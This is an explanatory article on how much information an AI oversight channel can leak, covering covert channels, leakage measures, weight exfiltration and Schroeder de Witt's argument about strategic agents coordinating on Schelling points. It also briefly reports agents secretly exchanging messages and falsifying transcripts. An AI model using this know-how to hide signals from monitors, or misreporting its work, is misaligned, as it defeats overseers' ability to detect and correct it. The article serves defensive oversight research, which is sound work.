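# How much information an AI oversight channel can leak while still supporting safety monitoring

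## Watching a confined AI system through a channel that can leak

In a confined deployment, an operator runs an AI system so that information can leave only through a few controlled links. Confinement protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its users' conversations and the host organisation's secrets. An outside overseer, such as a developer, customer, regulator or inspector, may still need to find out whether people are misusing the system or whether the system itself is misbehaving. The overseer depends on an oversight channel, a permitted link that carries reports, alarms, logs or telemetry out of the deployment. Any such link can also carry secrets. How much it can leak while still supporting safety monitoring is partly a question about codes and partly one about statistics. Computer scientists have studied the leakage part of this question for more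 than fifty years.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program, called the service, that belongs to somebody else. Even if the customer bars the service from every file except those it needs, the service can still pass its input on to its owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

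The operating system can block the crude leaks on Lampson's list, such as the service writing the data into a file in its owner's directory or sending a message to a program that the owner controls. The bill is harder to block because the owner has to receive a copy of it, and the amount can encode the customer's data. If the price always falls between $10.00 and $10.99, the cents can take 100 values, and even just making them odd or even can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the customer. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reaching zero would take much more. A service can also signal without sending anything, by varying how heavily it loads the machine while a second program observes the effect on performance. Lampson kept the name "covert channel" for paths like this one, which nobody designed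 to carry information. Later writers use the term for any feature of permitted activity (timing, length, the cents on a bill) that can carry information beyond its purpose, and this wider sense is the useful one for AI.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. The note instead proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything that the service puts into a channel. This is fairly practical for the bill, because the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the bill from them, and the vendor may turn the job down, much as firms do with purchase orders. For the load on the machine, the operating system has to hold the service to a pattern that the customer specifies, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. That can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding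 alternative for customers who will accept some leakage: bounding the capacity of the covert channels. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### From the bill to the safety report

In AI oversight, the service is an AI system, the customer is the system's host and users, the owner is the overseer, and the bill is a status report. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a roughly similar arrangement, in which the host has secrets and the overseer is an outside company. The department uses OpenAI's models in a cloud-only deployment, and OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers (programs that sort activity into permitted and forbidden), so it can independently verify that the department respects certain red lines.

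Masking works only partly here. The host can dictate how long a report is and when it is sent, but if it also dictates the content, a host that misuses the model will send a clean report every time. The overseer therefore needs content that the host does not control, which leaves the host with Lampson's less demanding alternative, a bound on capacity. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that nobody can fully specify how a trained AI agent behaves, so nobody can certify that it will not leak. When the host can neither write the report nor check that it is exactly right, the only remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which treats the outbound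 traffic of AI agents as an instance of Lampson's problem, likewise holds that a claim about a covert channel is a claim about capacity and needs a number.

### Three secrets, and who must not learn them

The weights must not reach thieves, and in some arrangements they must not reach the host either. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who controls a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to users. They distinguish thefts by speed. A very fast theft ends before people can react, one that takes days or weeks gives a response team time to step in, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that has lost its value. The weights are therefore the only thing in the building that size protects, though the size of the file overstates that protection. Brown,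 Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times. They assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

User and host data, by contrast, must be hidden even from the overseer. Encrypting the oversight channel protects the data from outsiders but not from the overseer, who is meant to read the channel. A name, a diagnosis or a ship's location also fits into a few bytes, and leaking part of the data can do as much harm as leaking all of it.

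If an AI system is compromised (controlled by an attacker) or misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), its messages must not reach an accomplice, which may be the attacker, another AI system or another copy of itself. A rule that protects only user data and model weights would let through a prearranged signal to begin an attack, because the signal reveals neither.

### The running example, in bits

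The arithmetic throughout uses one imaginary deployment. A host runs a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, the size Rinberg and colleagues use in their worked estimate. The deployment has 20,000 users, who hold 100,000 conversations a day, and it sends the overseer one status report a minute.

| Quantity | Value | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 8 trillion |
| Users | 20,000 | 14.3 to name one |
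| Conversations | 100,000 a day | 16.6 to single out one from a given day |
| Status reports | 1 a minute | 1,440 a day if each carries one bit |

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy extends the idea to any uncertain quantity X. It is the average number of bits needed to settle what X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If each of the 20,000 users is equally likely to be the one who matters, the entropy is log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits. Entropy is lower when the odds are uneven. An alarm that sounds in one minute out of a thousand has an entropy of 0.011 bits per minute, because a guess of "no alarm" is nearly always right.

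Mutual information measures how much a reader learns about a secret X from a report Y. It equals the reader's uncertainty before the report minus the average uncertainty after it, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the secret is whether a particular user logged in today, with even odds, and the report gives the right answer nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise. The reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the report leaks 0.53 bits. Mutual information is an average. Other measures of leakage are based on how much the report improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret outright.

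Capacity is the largest mutual information that a sender can achieve by choosing the channel's inputs. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as it likes if it spreads its message over enough uses of the channel. Noise therefore slows a leak without stopping it. If random errors flip one in ten one-bit status reports, each report can still carry 0.53 bits, so a sender that makes 1,440 reports a day can leak about 765 bits a day. Lampson made the same point about signaling through the load on the machine. However slightly the sender affects performance, it can get the data through with a suitable code, though perhaps very slowly.

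Some secrets are much easier to leak than others. Suppose each report is 1,000 bytes long and a thief controls every bit of it. At 1.44 megabytes a day, leaking the full terabyte would take about 1,900 years, or 19 years if the data were compressed a hundredfold. Naming one user would take only two bytes of a single report, and fifteen minutes would be enough even if the host cut each report to one bit.

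### Honest and dishonest reporters

The fifteen-minute figure is for the worst case, in which the program that writes the reports is dishonest. An honest reporter computes each report by a fixed rule from stated inputs, perhaps with random noise added, so it can leak only what the rule passes on from those inputs. For the alarm that sounds in one minute out of a thousand, a day of reports has an entropy of about 16 bits if the minutes are independent, so on average the reports cannot reveal more than that about anything. A dishonest reporter ignores the rule and chooses its reports to encode a message. The same one-bit alarm can then carry up to 1,440 bits a day, enough to identify nearly a hundred users. At that rate the alarm would sound far more often than the overseer expects, so a dishonest reporter has to leak less to avoid detection.

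How much less is hard to determine, because a leak may not change the message statistics at all. In the example of the bill with odd or even cents, if half of all customers have some private trait, odd amounts turn up half the time whether the service rounds at random or encodes the trait. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A monitor that sees messages, but not the private data behind each one, can know the exact distribution of the messages and still be unable to tell whether they leak a full private bit or nothing. The paper uses "honest" only for a prescribed baseline, since ordinary messages that do their job may already reveal something private. Restricting the form of messages gave a firmer guarantee than monitoring them. In a synthetic task of routing incident reports, a fixed message format left all the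 receiver's decisions unchanged and limited the remaining leakage about a private bit to at most 0.028 bits, whatever the sender did.

Dishonest reporting also happens in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

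Schroeder de Witt adds a reason to be wary of small capacities. An ordinary faulty program leaks arbitrary fragments, most of them harmless, but a capable agent can work out which single fact would do the most damage. If its accomplice would pick out the same fact, the channel has to carry only the answer. By this argument, a limit on bits also limits harm if any one of three conditions holds: the sender does not reason strategically, the sender and accomplice have no shared sense of which fact matters, or the capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact. In the running example, whether a certain official has a certain illness is at most one bit, so a one-bit report fails the third condition in its first minute. The argument is weaker for model weights, because the damage is spread over billions of bits. It also assumes a reader who knows the code, which a host may reasonably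 worry about when the developer both supplies the reporter and receives the reports.

A cap on capacity does nothing about the other thing a dishonest reporter can do, which is to keep quiet about misuse.

### Leakage against detection

Two numbers describe how well an overseer detects harm. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Suppose that 10 of the day's 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it raises only about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms are genuine. Because harm is rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether an overseer can act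 on an alarm alone or has to ask for more detail, which leaks more information.

Liao, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing under Mutual Information Privacy Constraints in the High Privacy Regime*, gave this trade-off an exact form. An observer wants to know whether a set of records comes from a harmless distribution p or a harmful one q. The observer sees the records only after a randomising filter W has altered each of them. With the false-positive rate held below a fixed level, the chance of missing the harmful case shrinks with the number of records n roughly as 2^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between the two filtered distributions, a measure of how easily data tell them apart. The problem is then to choose the filter that

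maximises D(pW ‖ qW) subject to I(p, W) ≤ ε₁ and I(q, W) ≤ ε₂,

where the two mutual informations are the leakage about each record and the ε's are the caps on it. If D is 0.01 bits, a thousand records bring the chance of a miss down to around one in a thousand. If the caps are zero, the filter has to produce the same distribution of outputs whatever the record was. D is then zero too, and the observer might as well toss a coin.

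A channel that leaks nothing about the records that hold the evidence of harm cannot support detection. An honest alarm about misuse can work perfectly without revealing anything about the weights, but it has to reveal something about what users did. The conflict between limiting leakage and detecting harm is sharpest in two cases. One is when the evidence is in the data that the overseer may not read. The other is when the reporter may be dishonest, which puts any secret at risk because every bit that can carry an alarm can then carry other information.

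*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a related limit for a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem, to predict some property of its final output, such as cheating on a test. The gain in accuracy over a monitor that sees only the prompt is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. Even if I is only 0.03 bits (0.02 in the natural-logarithm units that the formula takes), the limit allows a gain of 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain much less because it misreads the reasoning or misjudges what counts as cheating.

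For a given deployment, one can cap leakage and seek the highest detection rate at a tolerable false-positive rate, or fix the detection rate the overseer needs and seek the least leakage that allows it. Proofs are relevant to both versions of the problem. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for protocols that provably work and for proofs that some kinds of monitoring cannot. A proof covers every possible reporter, but only within its model of the channel, and Lampson's doubt about listing all the channels applies to that model. Measurements instead start from a real system. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* runs a collection of adversarial encoders against a monitor and measures how much still gets past. The result is a lower bound on leakage, since a cleverer encoder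 might get more through.

The detection rates come from experiments and working deployments, and they may not last. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports that overseers now examine a model's internal activations, chain of thought, actions and messages to other AI systems. It finds that current methods largely work but depend on properties of today's models, such as reasoning in readable text, that later models may lack. A classifier inside the facility that reads the chain of thought can reduce a conversation to one bit for the overseer. If the reasoning stops being readable, the host must still allow the same channel capacity for that bit, but the overseer learns less from it.

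## How much a report can reveal in theory

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret inputs. Earlier work aimed at noninterference, which requires the output to be independent of the secret. A useful report about users' behaviour cannot meet that standard, and neither can many ordinary programs. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) gives as examples an election, which must publish a tally of secret votes, and a password checker, which rules out a possible password each time it rejects a guess. If some leakage is unavoidable, a host needs a measure of it that reflects the actual danger.

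### A report as a table of probabilities

The theory describes a reporter by a matrix C with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible report. The entry C(x, y) is the probability that the reporter sends y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1. A reporter that uses no randomness has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. The observer starts with a prior π, which gives the probability of each secret before any report arrives.

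For the classifier in the running example, if the secret is whether one particular conversation is harmful, the matrix is:

| Secret | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Smith measures danger by vulnerability, the chance that an observer who knows π and C names the secret correctly in one try. Before the report, the observer's best guess is the likeliest secret. Afterwards it is the likeliest secret given the report that arrived. The prior and posterior vulnerabilities are

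V(π) = max_x π(x)

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_x π(x) C(x, y)

and the min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the second divided by the first. (Min-entropy itself is −log₂ V.) If half of all conversations were harmful, the classifier would raise the vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.945, a leakage of 0.92 bits.

If only 10 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, the leakage is zero. An observer who always guesses "harmless" is right 99.99% of the time, and an alarm does not change that guess. But the observer still learns a lot from an alarm, which raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. Leakage therefore depends on what the observer already believed and what they are trying to do.

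A host seldom knows what an observer believes. Min-capacity avoids the problem by taking the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, and it has a simple formula:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x, y)

The min-capacity, the most a channel can leak under any prior, is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column. A prior that makes all secrets equally likely always reaches this maximum. For the classifier, the sum is 0.90 + 0.99, which again gives 0.92 bits. If the rule has no randomness, every possible report has a 1 in its column, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible reports. Lampson's bill, with 100 possible amounts, has a min-capacity of 6.6 bits. Since no entry exceeds 1, a channel with M possible reports can never leak more than log₂ M bits, whatever program produces them. A host can therefore bound the leak by counting the possible reports,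 even if it does not trust the reporter.

Counting outputs also makes it feasible to check real code. Calculating a program's average leakage is about as hard as working through all its possible runs. In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) instead tested whether a program can produce more than N distinguishable outputs, using a model checker, a tool that searches a program's runs for a violation of a stated rule. They applied it to four known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each in 63 to 237 lines of code. Each could leak at least 6 or 7 bits, and for three of them the tool also proved that the official patch had closed the leak. The checks took between a minute and a half and an hour and 39 minutes. A host could vet a short, fixed reporting program in the same way, but this would hardly be feasible for a language model that composes its own reports.

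### Why average leakage can mislead

Before Smith's paper, most researchers in the field measured leakage by mutual information. Smith showed with a pair of programs that this can rank dangers in the wrong order. The example works for secrets of many lengths. For a 256-bit key, with every key equally likely, the programs are:

- The divisibility program prints the whole key if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
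- The truncation program prints the last 33 bits of the key.

The divisibility program leaks 32.2 bits by mutual information, slightly less than the truncation program's 33, but it reveals the entire key one time in eight, when the key is divisible by 8. Someone who sees the truncation program's output still has to guess the other 223 bits, with one chance in 2^223 of being right. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference. It is 253 bits for the divisibility program and 33 for the truncation program.

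Mutual information fails here because it averages a total loss in one case out of eight with almost no loss in the other seven. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains that such an average suits Shannon's original problem, where a sender uses the channel very many times, but not an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs. In the running example, a thief moving 8 trillion bits of model weights has to use the channel over and over, so Shannon capacity is the natural measure. For a key or a diagnosis, the chance of a correct guess matters more. A host that has to protect both kinds of data can use min-capacity throughout, because it is never smaller than Shannon capacity, as *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) notes. However, min-capacity may overstate how fast the weights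 can leak.

The choice of measure also matters for current AI monitors. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* defines residual capacity as the mutual information between the bit an attacker hides and the bit an accomplice decodes. Suppose a monitor garbles hidden bits until the accomplice reads only 75% of them correctly. The residual capacity is 0.19 bits, so by this measure the monitor has removed 81% of the channel. But if the accomplice wants to know one yes-or-no fact and the odds were even beforehand, their chance of being right has risen from 50% to 75%.

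Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between threats. Smith considers another program that always prints all but the last three bits of the key. It leaks 253 bits, practically the same as the divisibility program, but poses a different threat. An attacker with several tries would prefer this program, since eight guesses are sure to be enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the divisibility program may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when it has printed the key and can avoid guessing when it hasn't. Smith accepts that no single number can measure all such threats precisely.

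### Attackers who want something other than the whole secret

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, deal with this by letting the analyst state what the attacker is after. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's payoff from choosing w when the secret is x. Exact guessing pays 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Other gain functions pay for a near miss, for part of the secret, for one of its properties, or for success within a set number of tries. Vulnerability then becomes the attacker's best expected payoff:

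V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

A host cannot foresee every payoff, but it can still limit how much a channel helps an attacker. The same researchers proved what they call the Miracle Theorem: for every prior and every gain function without negative payoffs, a channel with a min-capacity of k bits multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most 2^k.

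The proof is short. In each column y of the matrix, replace every entry by the largest one, m(y). Since no payoff is negative, this can only increase V_g(π, C). But m(y) is now the same for every secret, so it comes out of the inner sum, and what remains is V_g(π), the best the attacker could do with no report at all. Hence

V_g(π, C) ≤ V_g(π) · Σ_y m(y) = 2^k · V_g(π)

The theorem also explains how an alarm can leak zero bits and still be useful. Alvim and colleagues (2014) discuss a cancer test that detects 90% of cases and gives 7% false positives, in a population where 1 person in 125 has cancer. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if a correct "cancer" is worth 124 times as much as a correct "no cancer", the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, the maximum for its matrix. Similarly, the classifier in the running example multiplies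 the expected gain by 1.89, also its maximum, for an overseer who values finding a harmful conversation 9,999 times as much as clearing a harmless one. Capacity therefore limits how much a report is worth to a legitimate reader as well as to a thief.

Many of the secrets that matter in oversight are facts about a record, such as whether a person is ill, rather than the record itself. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) proves that measuring leakage with a gain function is equivalent to measuring how well an attacker can guess some function of the secret, possibly a randomised one. A bound that holds for all gain functions therefore also limits the leakage of any fact that can be computed from the data.

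A report can even reveal facts about data that the reporter never touched. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who has one of three passwords and must switch to a different one. Somebody looking over the user's shoulder can rule out one of the three as the new password, which raises the chance of guessing it from a third to a half. If the user still has the old password on another website, the chance of guessing that one rises by the same amount, although the password-changing program has nothing to do with the other site. In a confined deployment, a count of conversations by language might similarly reveal where a ship has docked.

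The capacity bound also limits leakage about an outside secret correlated with the channel's input. Alvim and colleagues proved in 2014 that this holds for any correlation, known or unknown. Mestel showed that the bound is tight, meaning that for any channel, the leakage about some correlated secret comes arbitrarily close to capacity. A host can therefore limit what the count reveals about the ship without having thought of the ship, though the limit may still allow too much leakage.

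### The same bit about a key and about a person

Leaking one bit can be harmless or seriously harmful, depending on what the bit reveals. If a report reveals the first bit of a 256-bit encryption key, the chance of guessing the key doubles from 2^−256 to 2^−255, which is still too small to help an attacker. If a report reveals whether a named person has an illness, when the odds were even, it also leaks one bit and doubles the chance of a right answer, but from one half to certainty.

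Noise reduces both leaks by the same factor. If the channel flips the bit a quarter of the time, the larger entry in each column of its matrix is 0.75. These two entries add up to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. The table shows the highest chance of a correct guess for each amount of leakage.

| Secret | Before any report | One noisy bit (0.585) | One clean bit | Ten clean bits |
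|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 2^−256 | 1.5 × 2^−256 | 2^−255 | 2^−246 |
| Which of 20,000 users is the source of a complaint | 0.005% | 0.0075% | 0.01% | 5.1% |
| A yes-or-no fact at even odds | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Alvim and colleagues make the same point with a single program. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and the program publishes the password of one user chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the complete list, the chance of success rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, it rises from 2^−10 to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2^10, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases.

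For this reason the 2014 paper also develops additive leakage, the difference between the expected gains after and before the report. By this measure, the attacker who wants the complete list gains less than 2^−9,990, while the one who wants any password gains about 0.999. Differences can also mislead, since a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is much more alarming than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though both add 0.3. As a rough guide, the paper suggests that a leak is significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large. Additive leakage is sometimes harder to work with. For plain one-try guessing, finding the prior that maximizes it is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient for large matrices in general.

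### How leakage adds up over many reports

An oversight channel sends a long series of reports, so the host needs a rule for combining their min-capacities. For independent reports, the min-capacity of the series is at most the sum of the individual min-capacities. The matrix for two such reports has a column for every pair of outputs, and the sum of its column maxima is at most the product of the two separate sums. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a day of 1,440 one-bit reports has a min-capacity of at most 1,440 bits. This limit holds even if a dishonest reporter makes each report depend on earlier ones, because a day still allows only 2^1,440 different sequences.

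Whether the reports reach this limit depends on whether they are about the same secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) shows that the min-capacities of reports about separate secrets add up exactly. For repeated reports about the same secret, the sum is only an upper limit, because the reports may reveal some of the same information.

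Smith gives an example in which two series of yes-or-no questions leak very different amounts, although each question alone leaks at most one bit. Suppose the reporter answers one question a minute about a 256-bit key. If each question has the form "Is the key equal to this number?", k questions can sort the keys into at most k + 1 groups, so a full day of answers leaks at most about 10.5 bits. If each question has the form "Is the key larger than this number?", k questions can sort the keys into 2^k groups. The observer can then halve the range with each question and learn the whole key in 256 minutes.

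A host that lets the overseer send queries must therefore consider how much all the answers reveal together, even when an honest program provides them. Mestel proved that the total leakage of a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states grows either linearly or logarithmically with the number of steps, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel regards logarithmic systems as safe and linear ones as dangerous.

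Noise protects a fact less as the reporter gives more answers with fresh noise. If a channel reports the same yes-or-no fact as before and flips each answer a quarter of the time, an observer who goes with the majority is right 84% of the time after three answers and 97% after eleven. Leakage never exceeds one bit, because there is only one bit to learn, but after eleven answers the protection is almost gone. If the reporter instead stores its first noisy answer and repeats it, the observer is still right only 75% of the time. Differential privacy limits how much the entries in a column can differ between neighbouring sets of records, and so also limits leakage. It uses a privacy budget to track the loss of protection from repeated answers.

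Another rule from the 2014 paper is that when a report passes through several stages, the capacity of the whole chain is at most that of its lowest-capacity stage. If the host adds a filter that lets through only "normal" or "alarm", the content of each report can carry at most one bit, however complex the program that produces it. The timing of the reports would need a separate bound. When several reporters share a link, the order of their outputs also affects how much they leak. Kawamoto and Given-Wilson (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems*, found that interleaving outputs can hide information from an observer who sees everything, while some ways of interleaving reveal information to an observer who sees imperfectly. They also give a method for constructing the schedule that leaks least.

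Combining people's data into one number limits the total leakage but can still reveal one person's data completely. In Smith's election with k voters who each choose at random between two candidates, the tally leaks log₂(k + 1) bits, and someone who sees it has a (k + 1)/2^k chance of guessing every vote, or 11% for six voters. By the same formula, a count of how many of the 20,000 users did something leaks at most 14.3 bits about all of them combined. But an observer who already knows whether each of 19,999 users did it can work out from the count whether the last one did.

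### A sender that chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt argues that even a channel with a small capacity can do a lot of harm if a capable agent and its accomplice both pick out the same damaging fact. Such a fact is a Schelling point, a choice that two parties can both arrive at without communicating because it stands out to both. The sender then doesn't have to specify which fact it means.

In the running example, suppose an accomplice might be interested in 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each of the 20,000 users. Specifying one of these 20 million facts takes about 24 bits, and the answer takes one more. If both parties already expect the message to be about whether a certain official is ill, one bit is enough.

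Designers rely on the inference that Schroeder de Witt disputes. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, sends requests in fixed time windows and pads outputs to fixed sizes. Some covert channels are expected to survive, and the design is meant to reduce their bandwidth to a level "difficult to exploit in practice". That is a sensible aim for protecting model weights, but even one bit a day may be too much when the secret is a diagnosis.

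This can be described as data compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook, and information theory has always allowed the sender any code. Schroeder de Witt accepts that description but argues that it misses the problem, which is that the agents choose what the compression preserves according to the damage it will do. Schroeder de Witt also acknowledges that quantitative information flow already measures leakage by the attacker's payoff, but says that in existing models the analyst fixes that payoff in advance, while strategic agents can pick their own target.

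The Miracle Theorem largely removes that difference. However clever the agents are, k bits cannot multiply their expected gain by more than 2^k. This bound holds for all non-negative gain functions, so it does not matter who picks the target, or when. The sender's choice of code does not matter either, because the column maxima of a channel matrix with 2^k columns add up to at most 2^k. Strategy can bring the agents up to that limit, while an ordinary faulty program would usually fall far short of it.

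But the limit is a multiple of what the attacker could expect before the report. If the attacker already had even odds of guessing the official's illness, doubling that chance allows certainty. The theorem therefore limits how much each bit can help the attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small, so Schroeder de Witt's central claim still holds. A limit on capacity protects secrets that are very hard to guess but does little for those that were already easy to guess.

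Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions under which a leakage bound still limits harm. The one closest to the mathematics, that the capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, is too weak as stated. A fact at even odds has an entropy of one bit. The channel that flips a quarter of its answers has a capacity below one bit by either measure, but it still lets the accomplice guess right 75% of the time. The same problem arises with longer secrets. A channel that delivers a 256-bit key intact one time in eight, and otherwise delivers nothing, has a Shannon capacity of only 32 bits, even though it sometimes gives the attacker the whole key.

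The condition works better with min-entropy and a safety margin. If the min-capacity is d bits less than the min-entropy of the fact, the attacker's chance of guessing the fact is at most 2^−d. The channel that sometimes delivers the key has a min-capacity of 253 bits, 3 bits less than the key's min-entropy of 256, so the bound is 2^−3, or one in eight. To keep the chance below one in a million, a host needs a margin of 20 bits. A yes-or-no fact has at most one bit of min-entropy, so such a margin is impossible. Even limiting an accomplice to a 51% chance of guessing a fact with even odds would require a min-capacity below 0.03 bits over the whole series of reports. Schroeder de Witt likewise concludes that for facts of this kind, the condition amounts to removing the channel.

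A small capacity limits the harm when the harm is spread over many facts. Suppose an attacker wants to guess a yes-or-no fact, with even odds, about each of the 20,000 users and values every correct answer equally. Blind guessing gets 10,000 right on average. If the sender uses one bit to tell the attacker which answer is more common, the attacker can give that answer for every user and get about 10,056 right on average.

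Another condition is that the sender does not reason strategically. A short, fixed program that the host has inspected meets this condition, but that may not be enough. If the overseer chooses the questions, the strategy can come from the overseer instead of the sender, as Smith's series of questions about the key shows.

The remaining condition is that the sender and the accomplice lack a shared sense of which fact matters. Whether this holds is an empirical question. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same obvious conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that their success depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Two copies of one model would start with much in common. Schroeder de Witt concedes that it is far from clear how anyone could regulate what agents know in common, so a host would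 be unwise to rely on this condition.

The theorem does not cover a signal to begin an attack, because a badly timed attack has a negative payoff. Suppose an accomplice gains 1 by attacking while nobody is watching and loses 3 by attacking while somebody is, with even odds. Without a signal, its best choice is to do nothing, for a payoff of 0. With one truthful bit, it attacks half the time and its expected payoff is 0.5. A bound on the ratio of the two payoffs cannot limit a rise from 0, but additive leakage, which measures their difference, can still be bounded. The additive capacity that Alvim and colleagues define implies that a channel with M possible reports adds at most a fraction 1 − 1/M of the stakes, where the stakes are the most that the secret can change the payoff of any single action. This limit is half the stakes for one bit and 99.9% for ten bits. If the stakes are high, narrowing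 the channel from ten bits to one hardly helps, and the host does better to restrict what the accomplice can do. Schroeder de Witt similarly recommends that a security argument limit the outcomes that agents can reach with whatever communication they have left.

Schroeder de Witt argues that more capable AI will help monitors less than the agents they watch, because better monitors mainly improve inspection and capacity reduction, which agents can counter by disguising their messages and choosing what to send. An overseer could also test for a covert channel by posing as the accomplice, but this stops working once agents can authenticate each other. This argument is more speculative than the one about bits because it depends on a forecast of which side will gain more from progress. It also omits that an overseer and an honest reporter can openly agree in advance on the question whose answer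 is most useful for safety, so that they too need to send only the answer.

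## Capacity estimates for hidden signals in permitted traffic

The number of possible reports limits what their content can reveal, but a reporter may also choose when to send a report and how long to make it. Anyone watching the link can see the timing and length, even if the report is encrypted. To limit these leaks, a host has to estimate how much information each feature of its permitted traffic could carry.

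### From interference to bits per second

On a computer with several users, user X does not interfere with user Y if deleting X's inputs from any input history and running the rest again leaves Y's output unchanged. This test for noninterference establishes whether X can affect what Y sees, but it does not measure the rate at which X could send information to Y.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, calculated the rate by treating the whole machine as a channel from one user, X, to another, Y. Each use of the channel ends when Y receives an output. The channel's input is whatever X has entered since Y's previous output, and all other users' inputs act as noise. Millen proved that the mutual information between X's inputs and Y's output is zero if X does not interfere with Y and X's inputs are independent of everyone else's. Without interference, Y's output depends only on the other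 users' inputs, which are unrelated to X's.

The reverse does not hold. Millen's example is a machine with a single switch that any user can flip and Y can read. If nobody else touches the switch, Y can tell whether X flipped it an odd or an even number of times, so each trial carries one bit. If the other users together flip it an even number of times with probability q, the capacity is

C = 1 − H(q)

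where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. At q = 0.9 the capacity is 0.53 bits per trial. At q = 0.5 it is zero, although X still fails the noninterference test. But it is zero only as long as Y neither knows nor controls what the other users do. If Y knows how often they flipped the switch, the full bit comes back.

A host that counts on other people's activity to drown out a signal is therefore taking a risk. The US National Computer Security Center took the cautious view in a 1993 guide to covert channels, one of *The Rainbow Books*, its series of security manuals. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the guide tells analysts to ignore this and assume that only the sender and receiver are running. What remains is a counting problem, for which the guide recommends a later method of Millen's. If N(t) is the number of different messages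 that a sender can complete in time t, the capacity in bits per second is the limit of

log₂ N(t) / t

as t grows. Suppose a sender has two signals, one taking 1 second and the other 2 seconds. Every message starts with one of them, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). The solution grows like x^t, where x² = x + 1. That makes x about 1.618 and the capacity 0.69 bits per second. A simpler method in the guide assumes that the sender uses both signals equally often, which gives one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits per second. This is slightly too low, because the best code uses the short signal more often.

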